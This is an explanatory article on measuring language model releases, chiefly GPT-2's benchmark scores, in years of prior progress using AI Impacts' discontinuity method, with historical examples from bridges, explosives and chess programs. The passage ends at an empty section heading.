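# Measuring language model releases in years of prior progress

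## What does it mean to say that a language model was years ahead of its time?

The years-of-progress measure expresses the size of a technological advance as the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, has used it on bridges, explosives, ships and chess programs. The same arithmetic works for language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions or produce computer code.

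On an invented reading comprehension test with a maximum of 100 points, the best language model scores 40 in one year, then 42, 44 and 46 in the next three, so the best score rises by 2 points a year. A year later, a company releases a model that scores 56. At 2 points a year, that 10-point gain would have taken five years, so the release delivered five years of progress. Only one year had passed, so the score arrived four years earlier than it would have at the old pace. AI Impacts calls those four years the discontinuity. It reports only discontinuities of at least ten years, so this model would not appear in its tables.

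### Benchmarks, records and trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Because neither changes, a score from 2019 and a score from 2023 are comparable, at least in principle. The record on a benchmark, also called the state of the art, is the best published score at a given date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the best thing known at each date, so a stronger model that a company keeps to itself does not affect the record. If researchers know only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they enter it at 2015.

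The trend is the path of the records over time, and the prior rate is the average yearly progress along that path up to the last record before the advance being measured. AI Impacts leaves the researcher to judge where the relevant stretch of the trend begins and whether it looks more like a straight line or steady percentage growth.

Even the record that a model beats can be open to dispute. The LAMBADA benchmark asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, using passages where a person needs at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context to get that word right. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 got 52.66% of the words right, compared with 19% for the best earlier language model. But another earlier system, which could choose only among words already in the passage, had reached 59.23%. GPT-2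 passed that figure only after Radford and colleagues added a filter that stopped it from answering with very common words, which raised its score to 63.24%. The advance was about 34 points or about 4, depending on which earlier systems and which version of the test are counted.

### What the score can be

Perplexity is the score closest to what a language model learns to do. The model reads a text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Researchers take the negative logarithm of each of those probabilities and average them, which gives the prediction loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. For a text of N words:

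perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | all the words before it) )

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were picking among twenty equally likely words. Lower is better for both measures. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99.8 to 8.63. Those figures work out to a 91% fall in perplexity but a 53% fall in loss (from 4.60 to 2.16), while accuracy on the same passages rose only 4 points above the previous accuracy record. There is no reason to expect these three measures of improvement to convert into the same number of years. Perplexities from different benchmarks are not comparable either, since the texts differ in difficulty and some researchers average over characters or bytes instead of words.

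Accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right. It is easier to grasp than perplexity, but it has a floor and a ceiling. On the Children's Book Test, a model fills a gap in a story by choosing among ten words, so guessing yields 10%. When the missing word is a common noun, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, reports 93.3% for GPT-2, 85.7% for the previous record and 96% for humans. No later model could gain more than 6.7 points. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, or nearly so, because it leaves little or no room to show further progress.

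A model's score also depends on how many worked examples its prompt contains. When OpenAI called GPT-2's results zero-shot in 2019, it meant only that it had not trained the model on data from the tasks being tested. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, pointed out that tests called zero-shot often did include worked examples in the prompt. They used the term only when there was no training on the task's data and no examples in the prompt. They tested GPT-3 this way, then with one example in the prompt ("one-shot"), then with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. If scores rose 2 points a year, as in the invented example, that 6.9-point gap would equal about three and a half years of progress. Comparing a few-shot score with a trend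 of zero-shot scores would therefore credit the model with progress that came from the prompt.

Single benchmarks saturate, and each covers only a narrow slice of what a model can do. Two newer kinds of score are designed to avoid these problems. The first is a combined index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The main one here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Because different benchmarks can substitute for one another, the index can keep rising after some of them have saturated. The second is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need rather than how long the model takes. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, its time horizon is one hour.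 The scale has no built-in maximum, although any actual test has a longest task.

### The releases

The models that later sections measure are these:

- GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019), with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020), with 175 billion parameters.
- GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023).
- o1 and o3 (OpenAI, 2024 to 2025). These are reasoning models: OpenAI trained them to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The line starts with o1-preview in September 2024.
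- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), both 2026.

Some of these models were not fully released when they were announced. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published the results and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model for fear of misuse. This doesn't affect a record, which is dated by when the score was published.

### Why AI Impacts began to collect jumps

The measure is older than any of these models. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, started from the question of whether AI is likely to improve abruptly on its way to human-level ability. The group argued that if advanced AI arrives in a large jump, it is more likely to shift power, come sooner than predicted, and be disruptive and dangerous. The answer also affects which research is worth doing now. If progress is likely to be smooth, it makes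 sense to study when present trends will reach human level, but if a jump is likely, it is more useful to study how to prepare for it or get warning of it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work that people can) adds the more specific worry that a jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. How much effort to put into planning for that depends on how probable the jump is.

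People had argued for years about whether AI would see sudden progress. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) called the debate disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, preferred to look for past cases of sudden progress. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), she said that if somebody claims AI will see a huge jump, the natural check is whether technologies see huge jumps at all, and then whether anything about AI would make them more likely there than in other technologies. AI Impacts also offered rewards of $20 to $500, partly for examples of abrupt technological progress, in *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015).

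Warning time was part of the motive from early on. In *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, Hsu explained the bounties to general readers by saying that a steady rise could give societies time to adapt, which a sudden one would not. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016) lists among the project's questions how much notice to expect of disruptive change. The invented example shows why years are a suitable unit for that question. A planner who followed the trend at 46 points expected to see 56 in five years but saw it in one, so the four-year discontinuity equals the preparation time the planner lost.

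AI Impacts revised its view of how common large jumps are as it studied more cases. In 2016 Grace told Kumar that nuclear weapons were really the only case she could find of substantially more than a century of progress at once, and that big jumps should not be the default expectation. By 2020 the group had examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once on some metric. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the group treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

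Only two of the cases came from AI, and neither showed a jump of ten years' worth of prior progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, for which the earlier trend covered only two years of competition data. These cases provide little evidence about AI in particular. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that a jump is unusually likely for AGI, but called the question open.

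### Large, surprising, or ahead of the trend

Calling a model years ahead of its time may mean that it was a large advance, that nobody expected it, or that its scores were ahead of the measured trend. Sometimes one of these claims is true and another is false, and only the claim about the trend can be measured in years of progress.

The number of years of progress a gain represents can't be judged from its size alone or from its practical importance. Ten points is five years of progress where records rise by 2 points a year, and one year where they rise by 10. A single point would be twenty years on a benchmark that had been rising by a twentieth of a point a year. Penicillin was a great advance in medicine, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the diseases it treats. Grace told Filan that the previous drug had already been a huge improvement on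 what came before it, so penicillin fitted the pace at which treatment was already improving. A jump on a metric may also matter to nobody. One metric that AI Impacts declined to study is the weekly rate of seltzer delivery to Grace's street from one grocery store, over the period when her household discovered how cheap the store's seltzer was.

Surprise depends on what people expected, and their expectations may not have been based on a trend. OpenAI described GPT-2's results on question answering, reading comprehension, summarisation and translation as "surprising", since nobody had trained the model for those tasks, but conceded that they fell short of specialised systems. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 without using any of the roughly 127,000 training examples. That matched or beat three of the four baseline systems that Radford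 and colleagues compared it with. A year later, Brown and colleagues placed the same score more than 35 points behind the state of the art. GPT-2 therefore added no years of progress to the record on CoQA, one of the tasks people remember it for.

More generally, a language model can match the trend in prediction loss exactly and still surprise people who try it on a particular test. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's prediction loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. One of their examples is the performance of DeepMind's language model Gopher on a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing yields 25%.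 Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. This comparison shows how the score changed with model size. Converting the jump into years would also require the dates and scores of the earlier record-holders on that test.

A model might also land years above the trend that outsiders had drawn through past records and still not surprise its developer. If loss is as predictable as Ganguli and colleagues hold, a developer that suddenly spends far more on training can calculate roughly what loss the model will reach.

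## How does AI Impacts turn a jump into a number of years?

The calculation on the invented reading test follows a general formula. With r for the prior rate:

r = (last record − starting record) / years between them

discontinuity = (new record − last record) / r − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example of the method, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The same calculation works with the signs reversed for metrics where lower is better, such as perplexity or error rate.

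In AI Impacts' data on bridges, the longest span in the world grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, an average gain of 12.4 feet a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge opened in New York with a span of 3,501 feet. The extra 1,651 feet would have taken about 134 years at the earlier pace. Subtracting the two years since the last record gives a discontinuity of 132 years.

Some technologies grow by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount. AI Impacts then applies the same formula to the logarithms of the records:

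r = (ln last record − ln starting record) / years between them

discontinuity = (ln new record − ln last record) / r − years since the last record

AI Impacts applied this method to the relative effectiveness of explosives, which is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as a unit weight of the explosive. The record was 0.5 around the year 800 and 1.85 in 1942, so its natural logarithm rose by 1.31 in 1,142 years, or about 0.00115 a year. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. That raised the logarithm by 7.80, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old rate. AI Impacts reports a discontinuity of roughly 7,000 years. If the trend is instead a straight line through the same two early records, the jump equals about 3.8 million years of progress, though this is our calculation and not a figure AI Impacts reports.

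### Deciding what the earlier trend was

Choosing r, the prior rate, takes nearly all the judgement. Before measuring each new record, a researcher at AI Impacts looks again at the earlier ones and decides which past period is a fair guide to what should have come next. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, the researcher may measure a 1992 record against only the climb since 1967. This choice can affect the result more than anything else in the formula. AI Impacts' list of bridges goes back to a 105-foot span from the first century BC. Starting the trend there instead of in 1826 would cut the prior rate to under a foot a year and increase the George Washington Bridge's jump from 132 years to about 1,850.

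AI Impacts needs at least two earlier records to measure a jump, since a single one has no slope. It also doesn't measure a record if the value is too uncertain or if it suspects that earlier records are missing from the data, because a gap in the data can look like a jump. It made an exception for the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, because it could at least put a limit on how fast the earlier trend had been. A record that isn't measured can still help to establish the trend for later ones. With only two earlier records, the prior rate rests on a single interval, so if either record was unusually good or bad for its time, the number of years will be off as well.

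AI Impacts calculates the prior rate, r, as the average rate of progress between the first and last records of the chosen stretch, rather than fitting a line through all the records. AI Impacts uses the average because the researcher has already picked a stretch over which progress looks steady, so it is a reasonable estimate of the progress to expect each year. The average is also easy to check. But the records in the middle have no influence on r, and one big jump raises the rate used to measure later ones. This effect can be large, as it was for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1987 a new compound raised the record temperature from 35 to 93 kelvin, which raised the average rate since 1911 from 0.41 to about 1.17 kelvin a year. Soon afterwards another compound added 12 kelvin, which AI Impacts counts as a 10-year discontinuity.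 At the rate before the 1987 jump, 12 kelvin would have been almost thirty years of progress.

AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential (steady percentage growth) unless the data very clearly follow something else. It treats a curve that doesn't bend upwards as linear, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. It doesn't usually search for curves that fit better. This restraint is reasonable, because someone free to choose any curve could make almost any jump look like part of the trend. However, it can also exaggerate the size of a jump. The ship *Great Eastern* comes out about 400 years ahead by the usual rules, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if ship sizes were following a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a vertical line.

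When progress speeds up, AI Impacts generally waits for a third fast record before it measures against the new pace. The delay is sensible because one jump may be a fluke, but two in a row suggest that the field has changed speed. On the invented reading test, the best score rose from 40 to 46 in three years and then to 56 in one. Suppose it reaches 66 and 76 in the next two years. The average rate from 40 to 56 is 4 points a year, so the rise to 66 equals two and a half years of progress and comes a year and a half early. By the time the score reaches 76, there have already been two fast steps in a row, so the researcher starts the trend at 46. The prior rate is then 10 points a year, and the new score is exactly on time.

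Sudden progress doesn't count as a jump if it only catches up with the old trend. If the invented test had stayed at 46 for five years and then gone to 56, it would have reached that score on the date the old trend predicted. The last term of the formula subtracts the five years of waiting from the five years of progress, which leaves zero. AI Impacts gives the example of a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once, which also comes to zero.

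A standstill further back in the trend has the opposite effect, because it lowers the prior rate. AI Impacts' series for the tallest structure starts with a height of 5 metres in 10,000 BC and includes nearly four thousand years in which nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid. By 1884, when the Washington Monument reached 169 metres, the average gain was 1.4 centimetres a year. The Eiffel Tower added 131 metres five years later, which put it nearly ten thousand years ahead of the trend at that average rate.

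### Ten years, a hundred years, and "robust"

Extrapolating a past trend can give implausible results, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in the twelfth millennium, so AI Impacts has a researcher judge whether each discontinuity clearly departs from an established trend. If it does, the discontinuity is called "robust". When a trend is short, noisy, sparse or inconsistent, the next value is so uncertain that a record well above the best guess isn't surprising. The vaguer the trend, the larger the jump has to be to stand out. The Eiffel Tower's discontinuity is not robust in the series of tallest structures ever, but it is robust in the series of tallest freestanding structures still standing in its day, where there was more recent progress and the tower is only 54 years ahead.

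AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It doesn't derive these thresholds from anything, but they suit a study that looks for very large effects in old and unreliable data. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she had corrected too many errors to believe that none were left. She expected the list of large robust events to change by one or two entries at most if somebody rechecked everything, and would have been surprised by a change of more than three. An error of a few years in a date could easily create or erase a three-year discontinuity, but it would have little effect on one of 2,000 years.

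### What the 2020 study found

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions. Some came from readers who responded to a reward offer or to questions on Facebook and Quora, and others came from an image search for graphs with abrupt bends. It had not yet investigated around fifty of them when it published. The others led to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology (Grace's post has 37 in its opening lines and 38 in its summary). In these trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. In most cases, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much.

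Ten events produced those fourteen. For instance, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic broke the trends for both passengers and military payloads. Grace prefers to count events because anyone can define more metrics closely related to one that jumped. For each event, the table gives the years for one of the metrics it affected.

| Event | Metric | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
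| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
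| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

A large jump on one metric can result from fairly gradual progress on others. The first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of record ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane had the range until 1919, when sixteen years of gains in speed raised the transatlantic record all at once. The telegraph's jump of two thousand years also depends on a narrowly defined metric. Grace estimates that the 1858 cable was so slow that a message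 of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust discontinuity. This share estimates the chance that a technology jumps at some point in its recorded history. For a single new model, a closer estimate is the share of new data points that were large robust discontinuities, which averaged 1.4% per trend. In the trends with at least one such jump, the share was 4.9%. Although rare, these jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend.

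The collection shows that large robust jumps happen, but not that an arbitrary technology has a 32% chance of one. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so a typical trend probably has fewer. Even as an upper bound the 32% is rough, since AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. The share of new data points that are jumps also depends on how often someone recorded an entry. A series with monthly entries will have a smaller percentage than one with an entry every decade, even if the technology progressed in the same way.

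Comparisons within the collection are somewhat safer, though the groups are small. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they come to the purpose of the work. Sixteen measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six were closer to overall performance, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and averaged 0.3, none of them large. If the pattern carries over to language models, scores on a narrow benchmark should jump more readily than a broad index of ability. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all of them contained discontinuities. The twenty trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. Some of that difference may come from the method, since a trend that changes shape is harder to extrapolate and will depart from forecasts more often.

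Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the AI Impacts study to support the claim that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on the same goal. The argument is that such work divides into many smaller problems. If all of them need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks, and if they can substitute for one another, the separate gains tend to average out into steady progress. This is plausible, but the study's data do not establish it. Grace's list of questions still to investigate includes whether trends have fewer jumps when more effort goes directly into them.

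Google DeepMind and AI Impacts also mean different things by a jump. Google DeepMind assumes that general AI ability will rise smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, and expressly assumes nothing about the pace per calendar year, whereas AI Impacts counts only calendar years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, so part of the 7,000-year jump reflects a jump in spending. Counting in calendar years would tend to overstate how often technology jumps relative to the effort behind it, so the study gives Google DeepMind's assumption some indirect support.

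### Chess programs and AlexNet

The jumps in the study's two AI trends were well below ten years of prior progress, for different reasons. Chess has a long and unusually regular record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another on standard hardware and gave each an Elo rating, a number calculated from wins and losses against rated opponents. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), the best program's rating rises in roughly a straight line from 1984 to 2018, with one jump in 2008 equal to four years of prior progress.

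Readers can repeat the calculation with the association's year-end ratings. The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 in 2007, or 56.7 points a year. In 2008 Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,238. That gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, and only one year had passed, so the program was 4.3 years early. Some of the gain came from faster computers, which the association adopted at the same time, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Subtracting those 120 points leaves a discontinuity of about two years. The lead over the earlier trend didn't last, because the best rating in 2013 was only 3 points higher than in 2008.

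IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the win does not show up in this trend. Deep Blue ran on a machine built for the purpose. The association's top-rated program that year was an ordinary commercial one, with a rating close to the trend.

AlexNet had only two earlier records to compare it with, the minimum that the rules allow, because the contest it won in 2012, ImageNet, in which programs label photographs, had begun in 2010. The best program of 2010 mislabelled 28.2% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists best error rates of 25.8% for 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012. The rate of progress before AlexNet was thus 2.4 points a year, and AlexNet's improvement of 9.4 points in one year was equal to 3.9 years of progress at that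 rate.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) rounds this to a discontinuity of 3 years. AI Impacts doubted that the raw percentage was the right thing to extrapolate, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% should be harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. It therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate), which both give more weight to gains near zero, and got 4 and 6 years. AlexNet's makers also entered a version trained on extra images, which got 15.3% wrong. By the same calculations, that version would have been between 3 and 7 years early.

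All of these figures depend on how much results improved between 2010 and 2011. If the best error rate had fallen by 1.2 points that year instead of 2.4, the same AlexNet score would have been nearly 8 years ahead on the raw percentage. The ten-year threshold was also much harder to reach on some versions of the metric than on others. The last column below is calculated from the contest results using AI Impacts' formula.

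| Version of the metric | AlexNet's discontinuity | Error rate that would have been ten years early in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of images wrong | 3 years | none |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 9.7% |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6 years | 13.3% |

Measured by raw percentage, a program that labelled every image correctly would have gained 25.8 points, equal to 10.75 years of prior progress. After subtracting the year since the last record, it would have been 9.75 years early, which is still below the threshold.

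## Was GPT-2 years ahead on language modelling scores?

On Penn Treebank, the benchmark with the fullest history of earlier scores, GPT-2 was one to two years ahead of the trend over the previous four years. Measured against only the ten months before its release, when progress had nearly stopped, it was seven or more years ahead. AI Impacts' 2020 collection contains no language-model trend, so the figures in years below were calculated by applying the group's formula to the scores in the original papers.

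### The scores

Radford and colleagues trained four versions of their model, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. The training text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. They tested GPT-2 on eight collections of text that it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous record | GPT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
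| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 46.54 | 35.76 | 23% lower |
| WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 39.14 | 18.34 | 53% lower |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 | 4% lower |
| LAMBADA | Perplexity | 99.8 | 8.63 | 91% lower |
| LAMBADA | Accuracy | 59.23% | 63.24% | 4.0 points higher |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Accuracy | 85.7% | 93.3% | 7.6 points higher |
| Children's Book Test, names | Accuracy | 82.3% | 89.05% | 6.8 points higher |
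| enwik8 | Bits per byte | 0.99 | 0.93 | 6% lower |
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.08 | 0.98 | 9% lower |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 21.8 | 42.16 | 93% higher |

Some tests score a model on characters instead of words and report its prediction loss in bits per byte or bits per character, where lower is also better. GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight collections. The exception was One Billion Word, where its perplexity was almost twice the record. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark having the largest training set of the eight, which helps the models that train on it, and to its makers having shuffled the sentences, so earlier sentences don't help a model predict the current one.

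### Penn Treebank

Penn Treebank consists of text from the *Wall Street Journal*, with about 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. The record series starts with *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014), which used recurrent networks. These read a text word by word and carry a memory forward. Large recurrent networks tended to memorise such a small training set. Dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of a network during training, prevents this in other networks but had damaged the memory of recurrent ones. Zaremba and colleagues applied dropout only to the connections that don't carry the memory forward, and reached a perplexity of 78.4.

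That record stood for over a year. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015) only matched it, though with about 60% fewer parameters. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) then lowered it to 73.4 with another form of dropout. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) reached 47.69 by letting the network blend several probability distributions over the next word. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) set the last record before GPT-2, 46.54, by changing how a network represents rare words.

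Some of the progress in 2017 and 2018 came from a change in how researchers ran the test. In dynamic evaluation, a model keeps adjusting its parameters during the test, so it adapts to the articles it has just processed. A related technique, the cache, raises the probability of words that have appeared recently. The table gives the scores with and without these techniques, dated by the month each paper appeared.

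| Date | Source | Best perplexity | Without adapting during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Zaremba and colleagues | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| December 2015 | *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| August 2017 | AWD-LSTM, a model that Gong and colleagues built on | 52.8 | 57.3 |
| November 2017 | *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* | 47.69 | 54.44 |
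| September 2018 | Gong and colleagues | 46.54 | 53.31 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.76 | 35.76 |

The table omits some records. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* claimed an improvement of at most 3.6 points, so an earlier model must already have reached about 51. These gaps don't affect the average rate, which depends only on the first and last records.

From September 2014 to September 2018, the best perplexity fell by 31.86 points in four years. GPT-2 came five months, or 0.42 years, after the last record:

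prior rate = (78.4 − 46.54) / 4 = 7.97 points a year

discontinuity = (46.54 − 35.76) / 7.97 − 0.42 = 0.9 years

With logarithms, the prior rate is 0.130 a year, equivalent to perplexity falling by about 12% a year:

discontinuity = (ln 46.54 − ln 35.76) / 0.130 − 0.42 = 1.6 years

Both results change a lot if we calculate the rate of progress from the last interval alone. Between November 2017 and September 2018 the record fell by only 1.15 points, or 1.38 a year. At that rate GPT-2's gain would have taken 7.8 years, which leaves a discontinuity of 7.4 years, or 8.6 with logarithms.

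The average rate is the better guide. The record fell by 4 points a year until December 2015, then by about 13 a year until November 2017, and then hardly at all. A single slow step of ten months is weak evidence of a new pace, just as a single fast one would be. But the trend is so uneven that any extrapolation from it is imprecise, and even the 8.6-year figure would be hard to call robust.

Other choices about the series matter less than the choice between the average and the last interval. Zaremba and colleagues also averaged the predictions of 38 networks and got a perplexity of 68.7, the best score of 2014 by any method. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* left such ensembles out of its comparison as not comparable with single models. The main series also leaves them out, because GPT-2 is a single model. The series could also start earlier, with the perplexity of 123.2 that *Generating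 Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) cites for an earlier recurrent network. It would then include the large improvement by Zaremba and colleagues, which raises the prior rate and shrinks GPT-2's lead.

| Earlier records used | Average rate, points | Average rate, logarithms | Last interval, points | Last interval, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single models from September 2014 | 0.9 years | 1.6 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
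| The same, but starting from the 38-network ensemble | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| The same, but starting from 123.2 in August 2013 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Scores without adapting during the test | 2.4 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 15.4 |

Only the last row has figures above ten years, and they are the least reliable in the table. Gong and colleagues compared their method with the two models it builds on, not with everything published in those ten months. A single better score from another group in that period would raise the rate of prior progress and could bring both figures well below ten years.

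When progress is measured in perplexity points at the average yearly rate, no model could have been ten years ahead of the main series. Even a perfect model, with a perplexity of 1, would have been only 5.3 years ahead. Using the logarithm of perplexity instead, a model would have needed a perplexity of about 12, roughly a third of GPT-2's, to be ten years ahead.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides a check on these rates from a much larger dataset, which covers over 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on Penn Treebank and the two WikiText benchmarks. It fits a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameter count, amount of training data and year, to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater scale. With scale held fixed, better methods lowered perplexity by about 10% a year.

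On Penn Treebank, where the training set never grew, most progress had to come from better methods, so the two rates should be similar, and they are. The records fell by about 12% a year with adaptation during the test and 9% without it. The rates are only partly independent, because Ho and colleagues drew on the same literature. Even so, the last interval, at 3% a year, looks like a lull by comparison. At a rate of 10% a year, GPT-2 would be 2.1 years early.

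### WikiText and LAMBADA

GPT-2 cut the record on WikiText-2 by more than half but lowered the record on WikiText-103 by less than a point. These results look contradictory because both datasets are collections of Wikipedia articles.

The last two records on WikiText-2 before GPT-2 were 40.68 in November 2017, from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, and 39.14 in September 2018, from Gong and colleagues. At the rate of progress between those records, GPT-2 was 10.8 years early, or 16 with logarithms. Both figures pass the ten-year threshold, but they rest on only two earlier records. Starting the trend three months earlier, with AWD-LSTM's August 2017 score of 52.0 with a cache, cuts the discontinuity to 1.3 years, or 2.5 with logarithms. Because the result depends so much on the starting point, the trend is not an established one.

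Transformer-XL had set the previous WikiText-103 record, a perplexity of 18.3, a month earlier. Like GPT-2, it used the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. GPT-2 lowered the record by 0.82 points, which would be a ten-year discontinuity only if earlier records had improved by no more than 0.08 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods lower perplexity by 10% a year. Near 18, that is almost 2 points a year, which puts GPT-2 about four months early. Growth in computing power would have made the actual trend faster and the lead shorter.

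Ho and colleagues note that the two benchmarks share the same test articles. The difference arises because WikiText-103 has a different vocabulary and a far larger training set. Before GPT-2, the best score from models trained on the 2 million words of WikiText-2 was 39.14, while Transformer-XL, trained on the larger set, had reached 18.3 on the same articles. Those two scores aren't strictly comparable because the vocabularies differ, but GPT-2 scored about the same on both versions (18.34 and 17.48). Most of its lead on WikiText-2 is therefore a lead over models trained on very little text.

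LAMBADA has the largest fall in perplexity and the least earlier data. Radford and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a single earlier perplexity, 99.8, from December 2016. The benchmark dates from 2016, so any trend before that record could cover only a few months. A single earlier record isn't enough for AI Impacts' calculation.

The two LAMBADA scores were 26 months apart. If perplexity on LAMBADA had been falling by less than about 18% a year, GPT-2 was at least ten years ahead. If it had been falling by 10% a year, GPT-2 was 21 years ahead. But the 10% rate comes from ordinary running text, and LAMBADA tests only words that a person needs a long passage to guess. LAMBADA perplexity was also not close to a floor, since OpenAI estimated the human value at about 1 to 2.

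Another reason for caution is that the record predates the transformer. The best language models of 2017 and 2018 would probably have beaten it if someone had tested them on LAMBADA. Even the smallest of Radford and colleagues' four versions of GPT-2, about the size of the original GPT from 2018, scored 35.13. If there was unrecorded progress before 2019, the fall from 99.8 to 8.63 overstates what GPT-2 added.

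### Were the comparisons fair?

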